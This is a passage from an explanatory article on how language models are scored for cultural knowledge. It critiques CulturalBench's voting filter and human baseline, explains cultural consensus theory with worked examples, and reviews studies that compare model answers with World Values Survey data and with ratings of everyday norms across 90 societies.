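The shortcut explains only part of the models' success. If it identifies the correct answer to a share x of the questions and does no better than chance on the rest, then x + 0.25 × (1 − x) = 0.404, so x is about 0.21, or roughly a fifth of the questions. A large language model may have learned many more such associations, but this experiment doesn't show how many it uses.

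The hard version makes the shortcut harder to use, because the model can no longer pick whichever option sounds most local. But it can still call the kurta true because it sounds South Asian and the suit false because it does not. Another defence is to take the wrong options from the same culture as the right one, so that a model cannot simply eliminate the foreign ones. Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) told their writers to do this for *Macaron*, a benchmark covering 20 countries.

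### Questions with several right answers

When more than one option got four votes, the researchers kept all of those options. In the easy version, such a question lists four numbered statements and asks which combination applies. One asks how people in India commonly eat, and the answer choices are combinations of chopsticks, a fork and knife, the hands, and a spoon alone.

Models averaged 49.6 percent on questions with one right answer and 20.9 percent on questions with several, a drop of 28.7 points. For o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the drop was 45.5 points. The human score fell by only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models choose the most typical answer and miss the others, for example choosing chopsticks but not the spoon.

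This is plausible, but the answer key may also explain some of the drop. When a question has several right answers, verifiers are likely to disagree about some of the options. An option with four votes is labelled true and one with three is labelled false, so another panel could easily have produced different labels. These borderline labels lower the models' scores more than the verifiers', because the verifiers' own votes determined them. Checking which judgements the models got wrong could separate the two explanations. If the models are fixated on one answer, they should mostly reject options that all five verifiers ticked, whereas if the labels are wrong, the errors should cluster around options with three or four votes.

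There were also few such questions, at least at first. The 2024 draft had 86 among its 1,227 questions, and the models' average drop was 18.2 points.

### Where the human figure comes from

Chiu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 92.4 percent or mention a separate group who took the finished test. The figure most likely comes from the verifiers' own votes, since a second panel would have been difficult to recruit in places where five people were already hard to find. It is also consistent with those votes. At least four of the five verifiers chose the answer marked correct on every surviving question, so their average must be between 80 and 100 percent, regardless of how much they know.

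If this is right, the people who took the test had also set the answer key, and the filter had already removed the questions on which they would have done badly. We can estimate how much this raises their scores. On single-answer questions, an average of 92.4 percent means that all five agreed on about 62 of every 100 questions and one person dissented on the other 38. If we set one verifier aside and keep only the questions on which the other four agree, we keep those 62 plus about 7.6 on which the person set aside was the dissenter. That person matches the key on 62 of 69.6 questions, or 89 percent.

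Chiu and colleagues used a looser rule than four votes out of four, so a new person from the same population would probably score somewhat below 89 percent on the full test. The best model, which scored 89.6 percent on the easy version, may therefore have already matched a typical local's score.

The hard version has no fair human comparison. The 2024 draft reports human accuracy of 92.6 percent on it, almost the same as on the easy version, but the verifiers saw all four options together. Nobody seems to have judged the options one at a time, as the models had to.

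*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), a critique of cultural benchmarks, describes the 92.4 percent as a human "upper bound". It may well be one for people, but a model could exceed it, because always predicting the panel's majority would score 100 percent.

A human score means more when the people tested did not write the answer key. For *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test about food, five people with different culinary backgrounds independently answered a sample of 350 questions. They averaged 86.9 percent, against 81.4 percent for GPT-5.5, the best model tested. Their majority answer was wrong on 46 of the questions, so their votes clearly did not set the key.

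But the five agreed with one another (0.946) more than they agreed with the key. They must often have given the same wrong answer, unless the key is wrong in places. *CulturalMenuBench* takes the high agreement as confirming that the key is reliable, which doesn't follow. The five were also not locals answering about their own food, so their average doesn't show how well locals would do.

### Is agreement a good reason to keep a question?

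Filtering is useful because it gives a clear and stable answer key. If 90 percent of a population would choose an answer, another panel of five would very probably keep the question and almost never prefer a different option. A model that gets such a question wrong has contradicted nearly everyone. In BLEnD, by contrast, local reviewers accepted most of the British answers that the key had rejected. Chiu and colleagues add that cultural knowledge is hard to check against outside sources, so they wanted five people to confirm each question in its final form.

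Keeping only questions the panel agrees on limits the test to uncontested parts of culture. In the 2024 draft, the vote removed 1,259 of 2,486 questions. Some of these were probably badly worded or obscure, but others may have been good questions about customs that differ by region, class or generation. The rule removes both kinds, so the remaining questions don't penalize a model for assuming that everyone in a country behaves alike.

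Filtering also favours knowledge that is easy to state about a whole people. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* objects that generic questions, such as the one about Chinese utensils, risk testing stereotypes. Agreement among locals only partly guards against this, because verifiers can agree on what people "traditionally" do at a festival even when few people still do it.

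Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that five verifiers are a small sample and that a country is a coarse unit. They partly addressed the second problem for the United States and the United Kingdom by taking rejected questions that most verifiers had said they didn't know the answer to and sending them to narrower groups, such as people living in Wales, for a second vote. A question about a Welsh custom, for example, may have failed the first vote because the verifiers lived in England.

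This repair was sensible but limited. Prolific allowed such detailed selection only in those two countries, so questions about a custom from one Indian state or one part of Nigeria were not rechecked. The recheck also covered only questions that verifiers could not answer, so questions where they knew the custom but disagreed about it stayed out.

Elsetohy and colleagues handled disagreement differently in *Macaron*. Three new native speakers per country answered every question, and on average all three gave the same answer to 90.9 percent of them. When these verifiers disagreed with the writer's answer, the team discussed the question with both sides and corrected the answer key if the verifiers were right. Discussion can save a good question with a wrong key, which a vote would discard. But each question still ends up with one correct answer, so discussion works better for fixing mistakes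 than for handling customs that vary.

Five votes per question are too few for an answer key that keeps contested questions and records how opinion divides on them. If three of five verifiers choose an answer, the share of the population who would choose it could be from about 15 to 95 percent. The four-vote rule also counts every verifier equally, whereas cultural consensus theory gives more weight to those who seem to know more.

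### Scores since 2025

No CulturalBench scores for the leading models of late 2026 appear to have been published. The most recent scores are in *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of which language a model should reason in. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, scored 89.2 percent when it reasoned before answering and 84.6 percent when it did not. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 82.3 percent. Ye and colleagues do not say which version of CulturalBench they used, but the scores fit the easy one.

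DeepSeek's score is almost the same as the earlier best of 89.6 percent. If a typical local would score no more than about 89, the easy version can measure little further improvement. Higher scores could come from knowing more about the countries, but also from predicting the panel's habits or having seen the answers, which have been public since 2024.

Separate judgements still give newer models trouble. *CultureForest* (2026) tested knowledge of cultural norms in multiple choice, with each option judged independently, and in open answers:

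| | Multiple choice | Options judged independently | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 53% | 51% |
| OpenAI o3 | 92% | 51% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 53% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 96% | 31% | 34% |

Llama did best of the four in multiple choice and by far the worst in the other two formats. Having to get several judgements right may account for some of the drop in the middle column, but it can't explain why Llama fell so much further than the others, or why it also did badly in open answers. High multiple-choice scores are evidently a poor guide to which of these models knows more.

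In *Macaron*, many open models got only 50 to 55 percent of true-or-false statements right, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, although most models beat chance on multiple-choice questions. Closed reasoning models averaged 80.8 percent across both formats.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tested 21 models, also compares presenting options together with having them judged one at a time. It tests whether models can distinguish norms that hold everywhere from those specific to certain cultures. CulturalBench can't test this. One of its questions asks what people in Nepal avoid doing with their feet, and the answer key includes pointing the soles at others. A model can answer correctly without knowing that many people in Thailand avoid this too.

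## Inferring the answer key from agreement: cultural consensus theory

Researchers can use cultural consensus theory to infer the answer key and each person's knowledge together, instead of counting every vote equally, as CulturalBench does. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* page compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from people's answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder published the original model in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists, who often have to learn about a culture from a few informants who contradict one another.

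Tennis players agree with one another on questions about tennis more often than non-players do, because people who know an answer all give it, while people who guess give different answers. Cultural consensus theory therefore infers that someone who often agrees with the rest of the panel probably knows a lot about the subject.

### Getting competence from matches

Romney and colleagues make three assumptions:

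- Everyone on the panel shares one set of correct answers.
- People answer independently, without consulting one another.
- Each person is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions, which means the questions should cover one topic and be about equally hard.

A person's cultural competence score, D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess at random among the L options. Two people, i and j, can then give the same answer in several ways:

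| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | DiDj |
| One knows it and the other guesses it | Di(1 − Dj)/L + Dj(1 − Di)/L |
| Neither knows it and both guess the same option | (1 − Di)(1 − Dj)/L |

These add up to DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L. This formula doesn't include the correct answers, so a researcher can estimate two people's competence from how often their answers match.

Suppose Anna, Björn and Carl answer a long list of true-or-false questions about Swedish food. With two options, the formula for two people's match rate becomes (1 + DiDj)/2, so the product of their competences is twice their match rate minus 1.

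| Pair | Share of answers that match | Product of their competences |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Björn | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Anna and Carl | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Björn and Carl | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Multiplying Anna's two products and dividing by the one for Björn and Carl gives 0.45 × 0.36 / 0.20 = 0.81, the square of Anna's competence. Her competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Björn's 0.5 and Carl's 0.4.

Now suppose Anna calls a statement true and the two men call it false. Anna answers correctly with probability 0.95, because she knows 90 percent of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly. Björn's probability is 0.75 and Carl's is 0.70. If the statement is true, the chance of these replies is 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.30, or about 0.071. If it is false, the chance is 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.026. If true and false were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the statement is true is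 0.071 / (0.071 + 0.026), or about 0.73. The model therefore puts "true" in the answer key, whereas a majority vote would have put "false".

Each reply in effect carries a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)). Anna's weight is 2.94, Björn's is 1.10 and Carl's is 0.85, so the two men together can't outvote her.

The calculation needs at least three people, and with only three, a small change in one match rate can produce an impossible result. If Björn and Carl had matched on 55 percent of the questions instead of 60, Anna's competence would come out at 1.27, but the maximum is 1. A larger panel makes the result less sensitive to any single match rate. With 24 people there are 276 pairs, and a computer program looks for the 24 competences that best fit all the match rates.

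### Tests on questions with known answers

Romney and colleagues tried the method on a general-knowledge quiz so they could check the results. They gave 40 true-or-false questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. The competences they estimated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. In two university examinations, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

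The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on the statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students said the statement was true, and weighting people by competence can't correct an error that the most competent people share. The estimated probabilities were close to 0 or 1 throughout the quiz, so the model apparently gave this wrong answer a probability close to 1.

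With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, the method still got 37 answers right, only about two more than majority voting with ties broken by coin toss. In the published results, the model's answer never went against a three-to-one majority. It differed from voting only on the ten questions that split the students two against two. It got seven of those right, and coin tosses would have got about five.

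Romney and colleagues also calculated how many people a study needs. If average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence. If it is 0.5, the study needs 23. These figures hold only if the model's assumptions do. The same people also have to answer many related questions. As *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out, researchers can't apply a consensus model to a single question, because one reply gives no information about how much a person knows.

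### Checking for a single culture

In a study of a whole country, the assumption most likely to fail is that everyone shares one set of answers. Romney and colleagues test it by putting the match rates, corrected for guessing, in a table with a row and a column for each person. They then calculate the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern in the table each underlying factor accounts for. If everyone shares one set of answers and differs only in how much they know, one factor should account for nearly all of the pattern, and everyone should have a positive loading, a number linking that person to the factor.

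In the students' quiz, the largest eigenvalue was 13.95 and the next was 2.71, a ratio of about five. A common rule of thumb requires a ratio of at least three.

In interviews in a Guatemalan town, one set of answers passed the check and another failed. Informants sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and whether they needed hot or cold medicine. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America shared beliefs about the hot-cold distinction. On contagion, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variance and the second 8 percent, and average competence was 0.82. On hot and cold medicine, the factors explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicine. A majority vote would still have produced an answer for nearly every disease,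 with no sign that shared beliefs were missing.

The contagion results also show that the method is meant to recover a group's beliefs, even false ones. Of the 24 informants, 17 classified polio as not contagious, so the inferred key almost certainly had the same answer. That answer is medically wrong, but it may accurately describe what people in the town believed, which is what a researcher would need to test whether an AI system understands them.

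The check is much worse at detecting a culture that is only partly divided. Suppose a panel has 15 people from the north of a country and 5 from the south. Everyone knows 80 percent of their own region's answers, and the two regions have the same answer to three-quarters of the true-or-false questions. Leaving aside sampling error, the first eigenvalue is nearly five times the second and every loading is positive, so the panel passes. But the model estimates the southerners' competence at about 0.5 instead of 0.8, because it counts southern answers as mistakes where they differ from northern ones. On those questions, the model uses the northern answer as the key for the whole country.

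Later versions can estimate several answer keys at once. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) allows different groups of respondents to hold incompatible shared beliefs, and uses a neural network's representation of each item to predict the groups' answers to new items. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) criticises the eigenvalue method for assuming that few answers are missing. Its replacement estimates the number of cultures from the data with a Dirichlet process, which adds another group only when the existing ones fit the answers poorly. Such models could detect the southerners in the example, given enough of them, but with five people per country they would have little chance of telling a minority culture from one poorly informed person.

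### Ten AI models answer the World Values Survey

The largest test of AI systems with this method uses the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, trust, politics, work and family. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), its seventh wave ran from 2018 to 2023 in 66 countries, with random probability samples of adults and 259 core questions. *CultureLLM* (2024) explains that the samples should represent everyone aged 18 or over in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. Such samples describe a country far better than volunteers from Prolific do. People in different countries may still understand a question differently, and *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) notes that some scholars doubt whether the answers are comparable.

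In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the survey's data for ten countries and 146 questions in 12 domains. They labeled Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, which have little ethnic diversity, single-culture, and Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States, which have more, multi-culture. They then had ten language models answer the same questions as someone from each country would, using six differently worded prompts, which gave 60 sets of AI answers per country. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Llama and five of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. None was among the leading models of 2026.

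Pothugunta and Lalor used a simpler version of the theory that suits rating scales. It measures agreement between respondents by correlation and calculates the consensus answer as an average weighted by competence. They first placed the AI models among the human respondents and gave everyone a competence score. In some domains, certain models scored higher than the average person. They warn that a higher score only means a model's answers were closer to the majority's, and isn't evidence of better cultural knowledge.

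They then calculated one consensus for the people and another for the AI models, and used two measures to compare them. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding to the nearest option. The difference in variance is the share of variation the first factor explains among the models, minus the share it explains among the people. A positive difference means the models agree with one another more than the people do.

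| Domain | Consensus consistency, single-culture | Consensus consistency, multi-culture | Difference in variance, single-culture | Difference in variance, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.305 | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.150 | 0.202 |

On corruption, the models mostly reached the same answers as people but agreed with one another more, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On happiness, the models often missed the human answer and, for the single-culture countries, agreed with one another much less than people did, a consensus gap. On science and technology, they agreed with one another more than people did, but usually on different answers, which the researchers call a heterogeneity gap. Accuracy scores alone would show much the same failure on happiness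 and science, so it is useful to measure agreement as well.

### What the comparison measures

Each of these three domains has five questions, so a consistency of 0.88 across five countries means 22 matches out of 25. People rated corruption on a scale from 1 to 4, and an average of many ratings will usually round to 2 or 3, so a match is fairly easy to get by luck. The science questions used a scale from 1 to 10, and if the people's average rounds to 7 and the models' to 6, that counts as a complete miss. The scores of 0.36 and 0.48 may therefore understate how well the models understood attitudes to science.

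The happiness result has a stranger problem, because its questions ask for facts about a household. They ask how often respondents or their families have gone without food, medicine, cash or a safe shelter in the past year, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands probably give similar answers because few of them go hungry, which has little to do with shared cultural knowledge. Pothugunta and Lalor suggest that models have trouble reproducing lived experience, but a model has no household to report on. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, left out questions on life satisfaction and self-rated health for a similar reason.

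Even the more suitable questions mostly measure endorsement, and a German who distrusts science knows no less about Germany than one who admires science. Romney and colleagues warned that their model applies to shared beliefs and that "preference" data would need other models. In the Guatemalan study, they treated negative loadings as a sign that the theory did not fit. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula drops the minus sign, so a respondent whose answers strongly contradict the consensus can receive a high competence score.

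The AI side of the comparison is no easier to interpret. Unlike the survey respondents, the ten models are not a random sample from a population. Half belong to one family, and all were trained on overlapping text. Each model also supplied six of the 60 rows, which violates the assumption that answers are independent. The prompts also ask for a typical reply, such as how "someone from" Germany would answer, while the survey asked Germans for their own opinions. Sixty descriptions of a typical German should agree more than the opinions of a thousand Germans do, even if every description is accurate.

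The small number of models also inflates the difference in variance explained. With five questions, the first factor must explain at least a quarter of the variance among respondents, even if they all answer at random, and it explains more when there are fewer distinct respondents. If ten models answered at random but each repeated its answers exactly under all six prompts, the first factor would explain roughly 42 percent of the variance on average, compared with about 27 percent for 1,000 people answering at random. That difference of about 0.15 would arise without any real consensus, and it is as large as the reported figure for science in the single-culture countries. The models' real answers were not random, so the inflation is probably smaller, but figures of this size are weak evidence that AI models exaggerate agreement.

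Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis separately for each prompt and each model, and found that the domain mattered more than the prompt or the model. Larger models generally showed stronger consensus relative to people. Repeating the analysis by prompt removes the duplicated rows, but the models still have overlapping training data and describe a typical person.

### Using the whole distribution as the key

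Another approach is to compare an AI model with all the answers people gave instead of with a consensus answer. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from international surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each question, they compared the probability the AI model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it.

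Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. The example below uses a question with two options and three imaginary AI models:

| The AI model's answers | Similarity if the country splits 60–40 | Similarity if the country splits 90–10 |
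|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Each answer half the time | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| The same split as the country | 1 | 1 |

When a country is nearly evenly divided on a question, a model that picks between the two answers at random scores 0.91 for similarity, while one that always gives the majority answer scores only 0.51. A high score may therefore reflect only evenly spread answers, so it needs to be compared with the score of a model that answers at random.

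Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model from 2023. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved its answers closer to those of people there, but the model sometimes exaggerated their views. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42 percent called it acceptable. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent and "acceptable" 0.5 percent, and explained that Russians were conservative. A test based on the most common answer would have marked this wrong, but it wouldn't have shown that the model gave that answer almost no probability.

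Distributions of answers record how people divide on each question, so Pothugunta and Lalor's argument that comparing them ignores differences within a group isn't quite fair. But these distributions don't record which views go together. If half a country supports higher taxes and half supports stricter immigration rules, the two percentages don't show whether these are the same people or opposite camps.

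*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested for this with 193 World Values Survey questions. It compared a small AI model prompted to play members of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, with versions trained on what members of those groups had written on Reddit. The trained versions came closer to the survey's distribution of answers on individual questions. The prompted model was slightly better at reproducing the links between questions, but neither came close to the human pattern. Cultural consensus theory uses the whole pattern of a person's answers but reduces it to one number.

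### Why a single target answer flattens differences

*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) surveyed 105 datasets for testing cultural alignment. It classed 102 as focused on the majority and only three as accounting for diversity. All three, including GlobalOpinionQA, dealt with values. It seems that researchers in this field expect people in a country to disagree about morals but rarely allow for disagreement about food or clothing.

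How researchers score answers can also affect how models behave, because developers train models to do well on the score. If 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B, a model that always says A matches a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. A model that says A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time matches only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Scoring a model by how often it matches individuals therefore rewards it for ignoring the minority answer.

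Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, observed this in six small open models they trained on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Training improved the models' match with human respondents by between 1.7 and 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But a measure of how much answers varied between people from different countries fell from at least 17.5 to below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. The trained models also chose the most common human answer more often than people did. Larger models may lose less variety, but the incentive is the same for any model that has to match individuals.

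Asking a model for more variety helps only a little. Wu and colleagues told Mistral 7B, a small open model, to consider minorities and variation within each country, and tested it on 1,949 questions from Southeast Asian countries. Its average distance from the survey results fell from 0.400 to 0.385.

The wording of a question can also affect newer models' answers. Wedgwood and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 World Values Survey questions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers was 0.313 when it answered as if it were a person from the country, and 0.270 when it predicted what such a person would say. For Claude the wording made almost no difference (0.291 and 0.293). These distances make the models look less accurate than they are, because each model gave a single answer and the researchers compared it with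 the full distribution of human answers. If a country splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.4 away.

### When to use which

A consensus key suits topics on which people share an answer and differ mainly in how well they know it, such as kinship terms or which diseases people think are contagious. A distribution would be the wrong target there, because a model would have to reproduce people's mistakes to match it. In the Spanish general-knowledge study, 45 percent of students said that China uses the yen, so a model scored against that distribution would lose marks for always answering correctly.

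For opinions and values, the distribution of answers is the better target. If a country splits 60–40 on a moral question, the minority's answer is not an error. But estimating the distribution requires a large, representative sample. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates a share to within about 3 percentage points. The World Values Survey can supply such shares, but panels like BLEnD's are too small.

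Customs that vary by region or religion fall in between. If the same people have answered enough related questions, a model with several answer keys may separate the groups. Otherwise, researchers can at least report how the replies divided. A consensus key would be misleading for these customs even if the panel passed the eigenvalue check, as in the example of the northerners and southerners.

The choice also depends on what the AI system is for. Wu and colleagues recommend the majority norm when a visitor needs clear guidance, such as what to wear in a mosque in Dubai, and an account of the variation when a system serves people from many backgrounds. A system that simulates a survey should reproduce the distribution of answers, but one that answers a single person usually has to give one reply, and drawing that reply at random in proportion to public opinion would produce poor advice. Researchers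 can instead ask the system to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer. They can then assess its estimate of a country's disagreements separately from the answer it gives when it has to choose one.

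## Everyday norms rated in 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms measures how appropriate people consider everyday behaviour, such as laughing in a library or using a phone on a bus. Value surveys cover topics such as God, divorce and trust in government, but seldom this kind of behaviour. Between July 2023 and May 2024, an international team collected ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies, using 41 translated questionnaires. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes the design and the first results.

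### What people rated

The team combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to get 150 scenarios. The behaviours are arguing, laughing, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations are a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a park, a city pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. Almost every society judged the same scenarios, including odd ones such as bargaining at a funeral. The exceptions were Saudi Arabia, where ethics reviews required collaborators to leave out kissing, and Kuwait, where they required collaborators to leave out kissing and flirting.

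Participants rated scenarios on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the researchers coded from −2.5 to 2.5. To prevent fatigue, each person rated only a random selection of scenarios, about 33 on average. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each combination of society and scenario, which they call a cell. These cell means can serve as an answer key for AI models.

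A mean suits norms better than a single correct answer because it records how acceptable people find something, but it hides disagreement. A mean near 0 for kissing in a park could come from a society where everyone finds it borderline, or from one where half the people strongly approve and half strongly disapprove. A model could predict the mean correctly without being able to tell these two cases apart.

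The ratings were broadly similar around the world, varying far more between situations than between societies. A model can therefore predict one society's ratings fairly well from typical ratings worldwide alone.

### Size and pattern

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models can also predict how societies differ. They asked GPT-5 to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to estimate their average rating. They later repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model gave more than 67,000 estimates, five for nearly every combination of society and scenario, and the researchers averaged each set of five.

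For each scenario, they measured the size and the pattern of the differences between societies separately. For size, they divided the standard deviation (the spread) of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey means. If this compression ratio is below 1, the model understates the differences. For pattern, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey means across societies. It is high if the model correctly identifies which societies are stricter and which are more permissive.

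Suppose three imaginary societies rate singing on a bus:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey means | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| A model with the right pattern but differences that are too small | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| A model with differences of the right size but in reverse order | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1 | −1 |
| A model that rates everything one point too high | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

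The last row has perfect scores on both measures although every estimate is wrong, because neither measure depends on the general level of the ratings. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also reported the average error in scale points.

### How the four models did

| | Compression ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
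| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The models could predict which scenarios people in a given society find more acceptable, but they were poor at predicting which societies are more accepting of a given scenario. They also underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

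The ratios were low across models and prompts. After seeing GPT-5's results, Eriksson and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that the other three models would also have ratios below 1, and all three did. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is, or using a scale from 0 to 100, gave ratios between 0.41 and 0.55 on a smaller set of scenarios. The ratios varied with the societies and scenarios tested, and were between 0.53 and 0.68 for a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios.

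Eriksson and colleagues treat size and pattern as independent questions, but the two are connected if the goal is to avoid large errors. Someone who knows little about how two countries differ should guess that they are similar. Suppose GPT-5 has its average ratio of 0.49 and average correlation of 0.27 on a scenario. If we set the variance of the survey means to 1 and ignore any error in the general level, its mean squared error is 1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49, or about 0.98. Giving every society the same correct average would produce an error of 1, so GPT-5's estimates for individual societies reduce the error by only 2 percent.

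Stretching GPT-5's estimates until their spread matched the survey's would raise the error to 1.46, because most of the added differences would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.27, the error is smallest when the spread of the estimates is also 0.27 times the survey's. GPT-5's differences are therefore smaller than the real ones, but still too large given how weakly they correlate with them. Getting the pattern of differences right would improve the estimates more than widening their spread.

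The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. Claude's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. When these default answers were compared with the survey results from all 90 societies, the American results ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model. The default answers therefore resemble the models' ratings for the United States more than they resemble Americans' own ratings.

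### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The correlations varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models did well and badly on much the same behaviours.

The type of objection people have to a behaviour may help explain why. The survey asked some participants whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. The more often people chose "vulgar", the better the models were at telling which societies object to the behaviour. This held after controlling for how much societies differ on each scenario (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54). The researchers had registered this prediction before testing the three later models. They found no such link for inconsiderateness.

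Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so models have more text to learn from. Another possible explanation is that models infer these norms from a country's general reputation. In the Global Study, societies that gave more weight to purity, loyalty and authority were stricter about vulgar behaviour and tended to be more religious. A model could therefore use a country's religiosity to make a fair guess about how people there judge kissing in a park, without having learned that specific norm. Reputation is less useful for predicting how they judge reading a newspaper at work. Fifteen behaviours are too few to choose between these explanations.

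### Asking in the local language

The main test used English prompts, while participants had answered in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated it with local-language prompts for 16 societies and 30 scenarios:

| | Compression ratio, English | Compression ratio, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
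| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Claude's ratio doubled while its correlation rose by only 0.04, so most of the differences it added probably did not match those in the human ratings. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points across the four models.

Changing the language of the questions can create differences unrelated to norms. If a model treats the Turkish phrase for "extremely inappropriate" as milder than the German one, it may rate Turkey and Germany differently even if it would rate them the same in a single language. To check for this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language made the extra differences match the survey better in two of the models but not in the other two.

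Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the measured differences between the two countries. On a scale where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic.

The models did little better at estimating change within societies. Twelve of the behaviours also appeared in a survey from 2000 to 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. Across 120 scenarios, Gemini's estimated changes correlated at 0.46 with the measured changes, and the other models' correlated at between 0 and 0.24. Much of this correlation came from scenarios about headphones, which people now accept in more places. Without those scenarios, Gemini's correlation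 was 0.35 and the others' were 0 or slightly negative.

### Correcting for noise in the panel

A model can also get a low score because the survey means are imprecise. The median cell has 54 ratings, but some have one and the largest has 217. If individual ratings within a society have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of 54 ratings has a standard error of 1.5/√54, or about 0.2 points, and a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.4 points. Errors of this size matter because the published figures imply that the survey means for a typical scenario have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points between societies.

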